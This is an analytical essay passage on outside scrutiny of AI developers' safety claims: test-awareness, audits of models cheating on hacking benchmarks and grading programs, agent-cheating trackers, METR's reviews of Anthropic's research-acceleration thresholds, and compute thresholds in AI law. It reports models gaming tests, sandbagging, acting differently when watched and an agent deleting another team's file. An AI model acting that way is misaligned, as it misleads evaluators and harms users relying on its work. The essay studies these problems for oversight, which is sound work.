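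That caution matters more for AI than it did for reactors because a model, unlike a valve, may recognise a test and behave differently. OpenAI's card has a section on cases where the model reasons about how it will be graded. Google's has a section on whether the model recognised that it was being tested for dangerous chemical or biological knowledge, or deliberately did badly.

A large sample doesn't solve this problem. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model misbehaves in none of 1,000 honeypots. The Wilson interval then runs from 0% to about 0.4%. But if the model recognised 900 of them as tests, only the other 100 are informative about how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real, and the top of the interval rises to about 3.7%. A critic can do this calculation only if the developer reports both the number of trials and how often the model seemed to recognise a test. Developers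 can't be sure of the second figure, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

Some of the main conclusions in these documents are given in words rather than numbers. Google, for example, finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. To dispute this, a critic would first have to know how much acceleration Google would consider significant. Google's report also lists the key assumptions behind its overall judgement on loss of control, which gives critics something more specific to dispute.

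Few people have time to read documents like these closely, but the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed Anthropic's November card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The heading of one part, "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2", shows that he didn't accept all of it. He also explains that after so many system cards he now concentrates on what is new. This is sensible, but a weak test that a company repeats from card to card may get less scrutiny each time.

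### What a hacking score measures

A critic who has the sample size, the settings and the right model can still ask whether the test measures the danger at all. Cybench, the set of 40 hacking puzzles that SaferAI used in its cyber risk estimates, illustrates this problem of construct validity. In puzzles of this kind, the model is meant to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text called a flag. But a model can also get the flag by looking up a published solution, so its score may not reflect its hacking skill.

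CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, searched the logs of its own tests and found models doing this. It also found models that had tricked the grading program. According to Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, the government testers found cheating in only 0.3% of their Cybench logs. Kouremetis, writing for the security firm Dreadnode, got a far worse result when he ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited every run. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating. The share that they solved honestly was therefore:

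41.5% × (1 − 0.371) ≈ 26.1%

Someone who saw only the pass rate would overestimate the models' skill at these puzzles by more than half. For some models, the pass rate was up to five times the honest rate. Cheated passes made up about 15% of all runs, roughly 50 times the share of cheating in the government's Cybench logs. The two audits used different models and methods, but a gap that large suggests that people who don't look hard for cheating will miss most of it.

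It is less clear that the pass rate overestimates the danger, because some models got the flag by probing the systems that ran the test, an ability that would also help a real attacker. A model that instead found the answer on a website has shown little that would help it attack a company whose weaknesses nobody has published. Readers need to know how a model passed to judge which skills the pass is evidence of.

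Kouremetis also varied the instructions. As the warnings against cheating became stricter, the models' tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more under some warnings. A developer who publishes a score without the exact instructions therefore omits a detail that could change the score several-fold.

Kouremetis also notes that Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported pass rates near 100% on Cybench without an audit for cheating. Anthropic called the test saturated, meaning that models score too high for it to measure further improvement. The missing audit affects anyone who builds on the scores. SaferAI's experts estimated risk from the hardest task a model could solve, so a single answer copied from the internet could raise the estimate for a whole attack scenario.

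Problems like this are common in tests of language models. For *Measuring What Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading research conferences. Many of the benchmarks lacked a clear definition of the ability they were meant to measure, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. A company can therefore report a benchmark score accurately even though nobody has established what the score means or how large a difference matters. Bean and colleagues advise benchmark makers to define the ability first, prepare for answers leaking into training data, and study models' errors.

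### A common test of cheating

A test can also be designed to measure cheating. In December 2026, the AI security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of models that covers 17 benchmarks. One of them measures how often agents, meaning models that carry out tasks on their own, cheat on ordinary work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

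Gray Swan works out the share of runs in which the agent cheated in each scenario and then averages the 25 shares. These are some of the results:

| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
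| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Each company chooses its own tests, so readers couldn't assemble this table from the companies' own cards. The table compares all the models on the same scenarios, so a company can't blame a bad result on having harder scenarios than its rivals. It also includes companies that disclose little about themselves, such as xAI.

The ranges around these figures are wide. Faisal gives 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, and the upper end almost reaches the figure for Gemini 4 Neon. A buyer shouldn't read much into the difference between those two models, or between OpenAI's two models. The gap between any of the first four models and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too large to be sampling error.

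An average over scenarios can also hide which scenarios a model cheats in, and a buyer needs to know that. A model that cheats every time in one of 25 scenarios and never in the others has the same 4% rate as a model that cheats 4% of the time in all 25. The first model would be quite safe for a company that never gives it that kind of task. Gray Swan publishes free results for each model and environment, so a buyer can look at the environments that resemble its own work instead of the average. Gray Swan also keeps a public log of changes and has a page for reporting errors.

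Outsiders still can't rerun the test, because Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so they don't end up in training data. Outsiders therefore have to trust Gray Swan's judgement about what counts as cheating. Some people would call the deletion of the other team's file carelessness, and if enough scenarios are like that, the rate partly measures something other than cheating.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in a set of coding tasks so that a program can detect when a model uses one. All the tasks are public, along with the records of what the models did, so anyone can check the results or repeat the test on a new model. Developers can also train their models on the tasks, so a low cheating rate on them may soon be very weak evidence that a model doesn't cheat on other tasks.

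### When two outside tests disagree

Another outside test gives a different impression of the leading companies. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, defining cheating as breaking the rules or going outside the limits of the task. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates for five earlier models over 475 runs each. OpenAI's three cheated in 11.4% to 14.1% of runs, and Anthropic's two in 7.8% and 9.1%.

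The number of runs is public, so readers can judge how far to trust the differences between models. The Wilson interval is about 5.7% to 10.6% for the lowest rate and 11.3% to 17.5% for the highest. These intervals don't overlap, so if the runs were independent, the difference between those two models is probably real. AISI used an AI monitor to read the runs and warns that the monitor may have missed some cheating, so the true rates could be higher. A model that hid its cheating well would also get a lower measured rate.

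Anthropic's models therefore did better than OpenAI's in the British test but worse in Gray Swan's. OpenAI may have improved its newer models, or its agents may cheat more on hacking puzzles than on office work. The published rates aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Someone would have to run the same models through both tests.

A test's results can also depend heavily on how its makers express them. Gray Swan reports the chance that an attacker gets help with chemical weapons within one attempt, which is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be:

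1 − (1 − 0.014)^15 ≈ 19%

For Gemini 4 Neon it would be about 59%. These figures are only illustrative, because real attempts aren't independent. An attacker learns from failures, and a model may resist a whole type of attack. But Gray Swan did find that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. Readers worried about a determined attacker would want the figure for many attempts, though the single-attempt figure might be enough for those worried about casual misuse.

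### What the tracker could leave out

Gray Swan also has commercial reasons to care what developers think of its tests. According to Faisal, it pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private tests to AI developers. On its sales page, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, it offers to compare successive versions of a model in training with one another and with competitors' models. A developer could use this service to find and fix real faults. It could also learn which kinds of behaviour Gray Swan looks for and concentrate on those, which would create Goodhart's problem even if the developer never saw the private scenarios or cheated on the test.

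If large customers start choosing agents by their cheating rate, developers will work hardest on the behaviour the 25 scenarios cover. An agent that flatters a manager into approving a bad plan might do as much damage as one that deletes a file, but its developer would have less reason to notice. Gray Swan does have a separate benchmark for flattery and is working with Nvidia on 12 more tests.

Adding benchmarks may not be enough to spread attention, though. The tracker already covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads, and Google's newest models were among the strongest on that test. But Faisal's headline was about cheating, and the article reported the prompt-injection results near the end.

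## Company risk thresholds under outside review

A company gives up very little by setting a threshold while its models are far below it. In 2026 Anthropic's models came close to its threshold for automated research, and the evaluator METR twice checked the company's claim that the models had not reached it.

Anthropic worries that AI could speed up research on weapons, energy or AI itself. That could upset the balance of power between countries even if humans keep control of the AI. An AI with dangerous goals of its own could cause a catastrophe directly. The company watches AI research most closely because it knows that field best, and it treats progress there as an early sign of what models could do in other sciences.

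### Scores on both sides of the line

Anthropic's February report focused on Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time. The model had saturated or nearly saturated most of one internal set of research tests. A second set used scaled-down versions of projects Anthropic's researchers had worked on. The designer of that second set had judged that a model scoring under 0.6 could not match an entry-level researcher, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.613.

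A score above 0.6 meant only that this test could no longer show that the model couldn't do the job, so Anthropic reasonably looked for other evidence. But the threshold stopped being useful as soon as a model scored above it.

Anthropic used a numerical threshold in a biological test of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4. Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People using the model without its safeguards scored 63%, and people with only the internet scored 25%. Anthropic reported this as an uplift of 2.53 times, below its threshold of 2.8 times for stronger safeguards. Reaching that threshold would have taken a score of about 70% against the same control group. Every plan contained critical failures.

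Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards anyway, because it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for them. The 63% score was uncertain by 13 points either way, and a true score of 76% would have meant an uplift of about three times. Anthropic therefore added safeguards even though this score was below its threshold, after declining to conclude that the model was dangerous when another score was above its own. Both decisions can be defended, but they depended more on the company's judgement than on the thresholds, so an outsider who knew only the scores and thresholds would have guessed both wrong.

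### A survey of sixteen employees

Anthropic was running out of research tests, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that helps it carry out tasks). Anthropic wrote that none of them believed the model met the threshold. They said it couldn't manage vague, week-long tasks and didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities.

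The staff also estimated how much the model raised their productivity, reporting increases from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Differences between jobs may explain some of that range, but the range is also a reason to be careful with the same people's forecasts.

The summary left out that five of the 16 had at first chosen an answer other than the lowest, a fact Anthropic disclosed in the model's system card. The company contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

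METR objected that Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. Such a check can only lower the apparent risk, even if everyone is honest. If two of the other 11 employees had also misread the question, but imagined a harder threshold than the real one, their mistakes would have stayed in the results because nobody followed up with them. METR also thought people might give more reassuring answers in a conversation than on a form. It had seen only summaries of the follow-ups but found no sign of strong pressure, so it classed this as a minor issue.

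One of the five never answered the question directly. Anthropic told METR that this employee "was clearly answering something different", but still counted them when it said that nobody believed the threshold had been met. According to METR, an accurate summary would have said that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-ups and one didn't answer.

METR was more concerned that the lowest available answer covered every chance below 50%. If all 15 employees had put the chance at 30%, Anthropic could truthfully have reported the same result. A 30% chance of replacing a researcher is far too high to support a rating of "very low" by itself, though it isn't the same as a 30% chance of catastrophe. METR recommended adding an option below 1% or letting people write in any percentage.

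The survey's wording could also have encouraged reassuring answers. Its title mentioned ASL-4, Anthropic's name for a higher level of safeguards, and staff read in its opening that their answers were a main input in deciding whether the model had reached that level. The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered the wording and the small sample minor problems.

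Employees may also be poor judges of the subject. METR had become sceptical of what people say about AI's effects on their own work after running randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity. It particularly doubted that employees who had spent little time with a model could guess what it might do with better tools.

### Two gaps in the argument

Even a perfect survey would have left gaps in the case for "very low". One was Anthropic's assumption that AI research would become automated before other dangerous kinds of research. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it, such as a comparison of how models and human experts perform in several sciences.

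The other gap was more serious. Anthropic had argued that the model could not fully automate research, but METR pointed out that AI could speed up progress enormously without doing so. If AI did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while humans chose the overall direction, the danger Anthropic described could still arise. Anthropic's own recommendations to the industry covered models that could "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams, but its February argument addressed only full automation.

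### Why METR agreed anyway

METR sorted its objections by severity. A "significant" issue creates real uncertainty but doesn't change the main conclusion, while a "critical" one probably would. METR found several significant issues and no critical ones.

In the summary of its original review, METR said it would probably have disagreed with the rating based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because its own tests suggested the model could not automate research in the key fields, and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it doing so. Anthropic had privately sent other useful evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes, but METR did not think this was enough without the outside evidence.

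Much of the missing support for the rating therefore came from the passage of time. METR began its official review on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, and sent two versions of the finished review on 27 April. Customers were using Opus 4.6 throughout, so if the rating had been wrong, people might have found out through public use.

METR wrote two versions of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. It expected the company to disclose the missing answer and to add the word "modest", which Anthropic had left out when describing the survey's question about improvements in scaffolding. The second version drops both objections, but METR advised people to read the first.

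The review was a successful challenge in some respects. METR saw the basis of the claim, found a counting error, and got Anthropic to respond. The review didn't change the rating, which METR thought was right. Very few other people could have done the same. Anyone who had read the system card could have asked about the five changed answers, but METR learned how the survey was worded and what happened to the missing answer only because Anthropic shared that information.

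### Had AI doubled the pace of progress?

By August, the question had changed from whether a model could replace a researcher to whether AI had made the company's progress twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the threshold in Anthropic's July 2026 policy. It is met only if the company observes or expects capabilities to progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and if the acceleration is plausibly attributable to AI automating the work rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

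This threshold is much better for critics than "dramatically accelerate" because it includes a number and a baseline. They still need to know how to measure progress, and whether they or the company get the benefit of the doubt when the estimate is close to two.

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one of the company's leading indicators implied a 1.97-fold acceleration.

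The measurement is too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both descriptions are true of 1.97, but a reader who saw "not yet" would probably have imagined a larger gap.

In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold by then. The two judgements are compatible because an early warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the risk becomes high.

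### How METR got 1.9

On the same day, METR released a separate, larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team had spent 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's effort at about two and a half full-time staff.

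The main public measurement uses an index that combines results from many benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI designed the original, and Anthropic has its own version. METR compared how fast the index scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025, and estimated that the later pace was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to choose which models to include and what to assume about the spread of difficulty among the test questions. With other choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. According to Brinsa, METR said most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

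An invented example shows how the same recent scores can fall under or over the threshold, depending on the baseline. Suppose the index rose by 10 points a year in the earlier period and has risen by 19 points a year since. The ratio is 1.9. Anthropic did have a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, and if its normal pace was really 12 points a year, the ratio is about 1.6. If instead the 10 points already included some help from AI, and progress without it would have been 10% slower, at 9 points a year, the ratio is about 2.1 and the models are over the threshold.

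Adding models from other developers lowered METR's estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, making its later progress look too fast, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. A critic arguing that Anthropic hasn't crossed the threshold could start here.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on clearly specified tasks, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them. They based this on private evidence as well as the index, so refuting the index's figure of 1.9 would not have refuted their conclusion. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the effect on messier work is less clear, because much of the evidence comes from tasks with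 definite answers.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

The threshold also requires AI to be plausibly responsible for the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025.

This guess could decide the matter, depending on how one reads the policy. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI on its own has raised the pace to:

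1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72 times

Readers who think AI alone must double the pace would say Anthropic is still below the threshold, while those who think the total must double, with AI as the main cause, would say 1.9 is close enough to argue about. The wording "plausibly attributable" seems to favour the second reading.

Cotra, who works at METR but didn't work on this study or see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. A few days earlier, in the filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

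Cotra also estimates how much more research labour the company would need to double the pace of AI progress. Progress depends on computing power as well as better methods, so if computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve more than twice as fast, and she estimates two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes labour and experiments, and experiments need computing power too. If labour and experiments matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so doubling it requires four times the labour and tripling it requires nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so her rough guess for the present is ten times the labour.

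Anthropic's staff had given a similar figure in informal polls on the company's chat system. On average, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR, already sceptical of staff surveys, regarded the polls as very loose evidence. Cotra's calculation shows how a twelvefold gain for individuals could produce only a doubling for the company, though it doesn't make the polls reliable.

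### What METR could see and what it could show

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Cotra, the redactions included METR's reasons for thinking that AI caused most of the acceleration. Outsiders can therefore argue about the benchmark index, which bears on the first half of the threshold, but they can say much less about the second half. They can't easily fill the gap with public information. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looks only at released models could still argue that there was a single jump and the underlying pace has not changed. The data on unreleased models makes this argument much harder to believe.

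METR reports that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic had no immediate comment when the Associated Press asked about the findings. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, later replied on X. In posts that Brinsa quotes from the Associated Press, he said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up research but it was "hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

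This is a better reason for secrecy than most companies have. If the danger is that AI research speeds up too much, publishing a guide to speeding it up could make it worse. But the same reason could justify withholding almost any good evidence on the subject, because whatever explains why Anthropic is moving faster is likely to be useful to its rivals. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had financial reasons to care how investors and competitors saw its progress.

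METR did not endorse the reasoning. It said that the redactions left people relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". It also published a table of which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can at least see where the gaps are.

METR's terms with Anthropic varied considerably over the year:

| Subject of METR's review | What METR had to work with | Anthropic's control over the text |
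|---|---|---|
| Automated research, February report | Survey questions, summaries of the follow-ups and other private material | Could redact or veto it, but did neither |
| Mythos 5.1, before release | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and ten business days of testing | Could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text |
| Misalignment, August report | The company's internal version of the report | Could redact or veto it, but did neither |
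| Pace of research, August to October | Extensive internal data and about 15 interviews | Could redact non-public information, and removed most of the best evidence |

METR (2026) noted in its summary that it was not paid for the check on Mythos 5.1. Chan and Huamani report that METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. METR therefore doesn't depend on a client's fee, as a paid auditor would. It still depends on the companies for access, which is a weaker form of the same problem, since an evaluator known for harsh reviews might get fewer invitations.

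Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight" and say they expect different terms in future. They made minor changes after Anthropic commented but changed no conclusions. In the spring, METR had said it wanted companies to lose their general right of veto and keep only the right to redact. The terms of the November study were close to that. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, and could say whether a finding depended significantly on something readers could not see.

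The company left alone two reviews it could have vetoed, but heavily redacted a study for which it had given much better access. The obvious explanation is that METR had seen more that the company wanted to keep private. Evaluators who ask for deeper access should probably expect more redactions, and their readers will then have to trust them more. But this depends on the subject. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered the danger that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers. METR reported that nothing redacted was important to its conclusions, except where noted in the text.

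Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions in the November study, but thought a redacted study was better than none. He also supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the full version from Anthropic. Members of Congress could then examine the evidence without Anthropic's rivals seeing it, if nobody leaked it.

### Who gets to move the line

Anthropic changed its thresholds during the year as well as its evidence. Its August report lists new wording for the thresholds on automated AI research and on novel biological and chemical weapons, along with changes to how the company handles redactions and how people review the reports.

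Some revision was unavoidable, because a company that kept using a test on which every model scored near the top would keep its threshold stable but learn nothing from the results. In February Anthropic had already said that it was getting harder to show what its best model couldn't do, and that it expected judgements like the one in the staff survey to become much more ambiguous. It hoped to develop new methods as the old tests saturated.

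The new approach also addresses some of METR's criticisms. METR had asked for measures that would show acceleration earlier, such as algorithmic efficiency over time, and had complained that the February argument dealt only with full automation. A threshold based on the pace of progress covers partial automation too. In February, Anthropic had only a rough, early-stage measure of that pace, and it said with low confidence that progress had been fairly steady over the previous year or so. METR now thinks the acceleration began around October 2025, only a few months before that report, so there would have been very few new models to measure.

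A company that rewords a threshold in July and reports in August that its models are just under the new threshold will look as if it chose the wording to suit the models. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this, and a doubling is an obvious place to draw a line. An outside body could remove the suspicion by approving changes, or the company could judge each model by both wordings for a while, as the French statisticians did with their two price indexes.

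Mowshowitz's complaint, that companies should honour a threshold even when they think a particular crossing shouldn't count, applies well here. Anthropic could give good reasons for saying it had not yet crossed the threshold, since its estimate was below two and it thought the true figure was probably lower. A company near a threshold will nearly always have some good reason to say this, because measurements are uncertain and its staff understand their own models best. A rule for close cases would have helped more than a better estimate. The stricter rule suggested for the hypothetical network test would count any interval that includes two as a crossing, including METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

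Such a rule would produce false alarms, which matters if the consequences of crossing the threshold are burdensome. In February the immediate consequence was mild. Anthropic said it would have to make its risk reports more comprehensive if it became less confident that its model could not fully automate research. A false alarm would then require some extra writing. A missed alarm could leave the company and everyone else poorly informed while progress was speeding up, so the uncertainty should count against the company. If crossing the threshold meant halting development, Anthropic would have a stronger case for demanding better evidence first, but also a stronger motive to find the evidence inadequate.

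The threshold prompted some scrutiny but didn't stop anything. METR had a definite claim to check, and Cotra could compare public findings with the company's wording. Mowshowitz collected earlier estimates that turned out to be low, including researcher Ryan Greenblatt's forecast of a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. If Anthropic had promised only to watch for "significant" acceleration, it could have said in August that it was doing so, and nobody could have shown that the answer depended on the difference between 1.97 and 2.

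Mowshowitz was sceptical of the reports at first but has become more favourable to them. After reading the August one, he wrote that Anthropic was revealing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it did not have to disclose. Anthropic drew most of the criticism in this dispute partly because it gave METR so much to criticise, and a company that sees this may decide to publish less.

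### Other companies' frameworks and ratings

In December 2025, SaferAI researchers scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Most of the companies had not said in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, or what level of AI ability would make them pause development, so critics had few specific commitments to check. If a company doesn't say what it will do when a threshold is crossed, it can cross that threshold without breaking any promise.

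SaferAI also calculated that a company would score 52% if it adopted the best existing practice on every criterion. Such a combined score can be far above the highest individual score because companies are good at different things. If one company scores 60% on setting limits and 10% on governance, and another scores the reverse, each averages 35%, but a company that copied the better half of each would score 60%. The difficulty of the problem therefore can't fully explain the low scores, since another company was often already doing what a framework lacked. But a framework score measures what a company has written down, while the dispute over 1.97 was about how a company applied its written rule, which could not have been predicted from reading the rule.

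Outside testers can also confirm that a danger is as serious as a company says. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra a "Critical" rating for cybersecurity. On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that both models had broken into its hardest simulated company network, without help, in every run they completed. The institute said this supported OpenAI's rating.

The task was easier in some ways because OpenAI's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake had given the models extra access at the start. The institute disclosed all this, so readers can decide how much to discount the result. Someone who thinks the rating is too severe could ask for another run with the mistake fixed and defenders present. However, the case for a severe rating also rests on the original security research both models did during the test.

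OpenAI had little reason to dispute a finding that agreed with its own rating, so the case doesn't show what would happen if the institute found a model more dangerous than its developer had said. The network may not help much in settling such a dispute. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in, and two later models succeeded every time, so the institute will need a harder network to tell whether the next model is more dangerous than these two.

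## Numbers in AI laws, regulatory filings and lawsuits

Anthropic could reword its threshold for automated research because it wrote the policy, but a company can't reword a threshold set by law. Crossing a legal threshold brings legal duties even if the company thinks its model is harmless. The European Union and California both based their thresholds on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

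The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, then assess and reduce the risk. The threshold mostly determines who has to argue first, because the developer can still argue that its model is less capable than the count suggests, and the Commission can still designate a model that used fewer operations.

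California's SB 53 relies much more heavily on its compute threshold than the EU's AI Act does, because officials have no way to add a dangerous model that falls below it. According to National Law Review, the law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained one or started to. The strictest duties apply to frontier developers whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

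### Claude models below California's line

When SB 53 passed in 2025, the law firm Orrick expected it to cover more companies over time because of faster computers and continued investment (*California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). Anthropic also expected growth, telling the programmer Willison (2025) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger.

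In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, attributes this to better algorithms, which have recently improved models more than larger training runs have. 机器之心's Chinese news report on his post, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), adds that he thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run.

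Whether SB 53 covers these models depends on which operations it counts. The statute includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish clarified that the company's figure also includes the later stages of training, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. The two counts therefore seem to cover much the same training.

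The EU's AI Act and California's law may differ over synthetic data, which is training text that other models have written. The EU's Act counts the computing used to produce it, but California's definition doesn't mention it. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations for training and another 5 × 10^25 to generate the training text. If both count, the total is 1.2 × 10^26 and the model is over California's threshold, but if only the training counts, the model is under it.

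"Most" also allows exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more than 10^26 operations. One such model would make Anthropic a frontier developer, so it would still have to publish a safety framework.

But several of SB 53's provisions apply to individual models. A developer must publish a transparency report before releasing a frontier model, so a Claude model trained with less than the threshold of 10^26 operations wouldn't need one, though Anthropic publishes system cards anyway. More seriously, the statute defines both "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident" in terms of frontier models, so harm from a smaller model would meet neither definition, regardless of the number of deaths. A company whose models all stayed below the threshold would have no duties under the law.

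### The case for a crude number

A count of operations is still useful because a developer can work it out before training begins:

operations = chips × operations per second × share of capacity used × seconds

Suppose a company has 25,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, and training uses 40% of their capacity. The chips then perform 10^19 operations a second, so the company reaches 10^25 operations in less than 12 days and 10^26 in about 116 days. An inspector with the company's records could check the number of chips and how long they ran. A university laboratory with 50 chips would know that it was exempt without testing anything.

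Counting the operations used to train a model also avoids some of the problems with tests of ability. A model can behave better when it detects a honeypot, but this doesn't lower the count. Nobody has to decide whether a hacking puzzle resembles a real attack, either.

California's legislators valued these advantages. The state's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the Department of Technology to recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will cover them, how simple the definitions are to apply, and whether other people can verify the answer. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* sets out the definitions under review.

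The count is much harder to verify from outside the company. Nesov had guessed from chips and prices that an earlier group of Claude models took about 3 × 10^26 operations each to train. After Anthropic's disclosure, he halved his estimate of the hardware and reconsidered several other assumptions. SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish their counts, so a company first decides privately whether the law covers its model, much as New York employers do under Local Law 144. The difference is that an investigator with access to the records could show that an AI company had miscounted.

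The larger problem is that a fixed threshold covers less each year as algorithms improve. If developers became three times as efficient every year, matching a model that took 10^26 operations to train would take about 3.3 × 10^25 a year later and 1.1 × 10^25 after two years. After three years it would take 3.7 × 10^24, so even an accurate count would put the new model below the European threshold as well.

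Some proposed treaties would limit AI by monitoring large groups of chips. backslashN worries that dangerous models may soon need so little computing that nobody would notice the training. Nesov replied that this depends on how much computing the most dangerous abilities require, which may still be a lot.

One remedy is to lower the compute threshold and add a financial test. Anthropic (2026) proposed in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, that US federal law should cover developers that use more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A lower compute threshold would cover some harmless models, but the burden is modest when the main consequence is extra reporting. The financial test would exempt small companies. Anthropic also suggested moving to a threshold based on models' abilities if dangerous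 models become cheaper to train.

California can't update the definitions in SB 53 quickly. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general update them, but the final version only lets the Department of Technology recommend changes to the legislature, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. The European Commission can amend its threshold without a new act, although the European Parliament and the member states can object.

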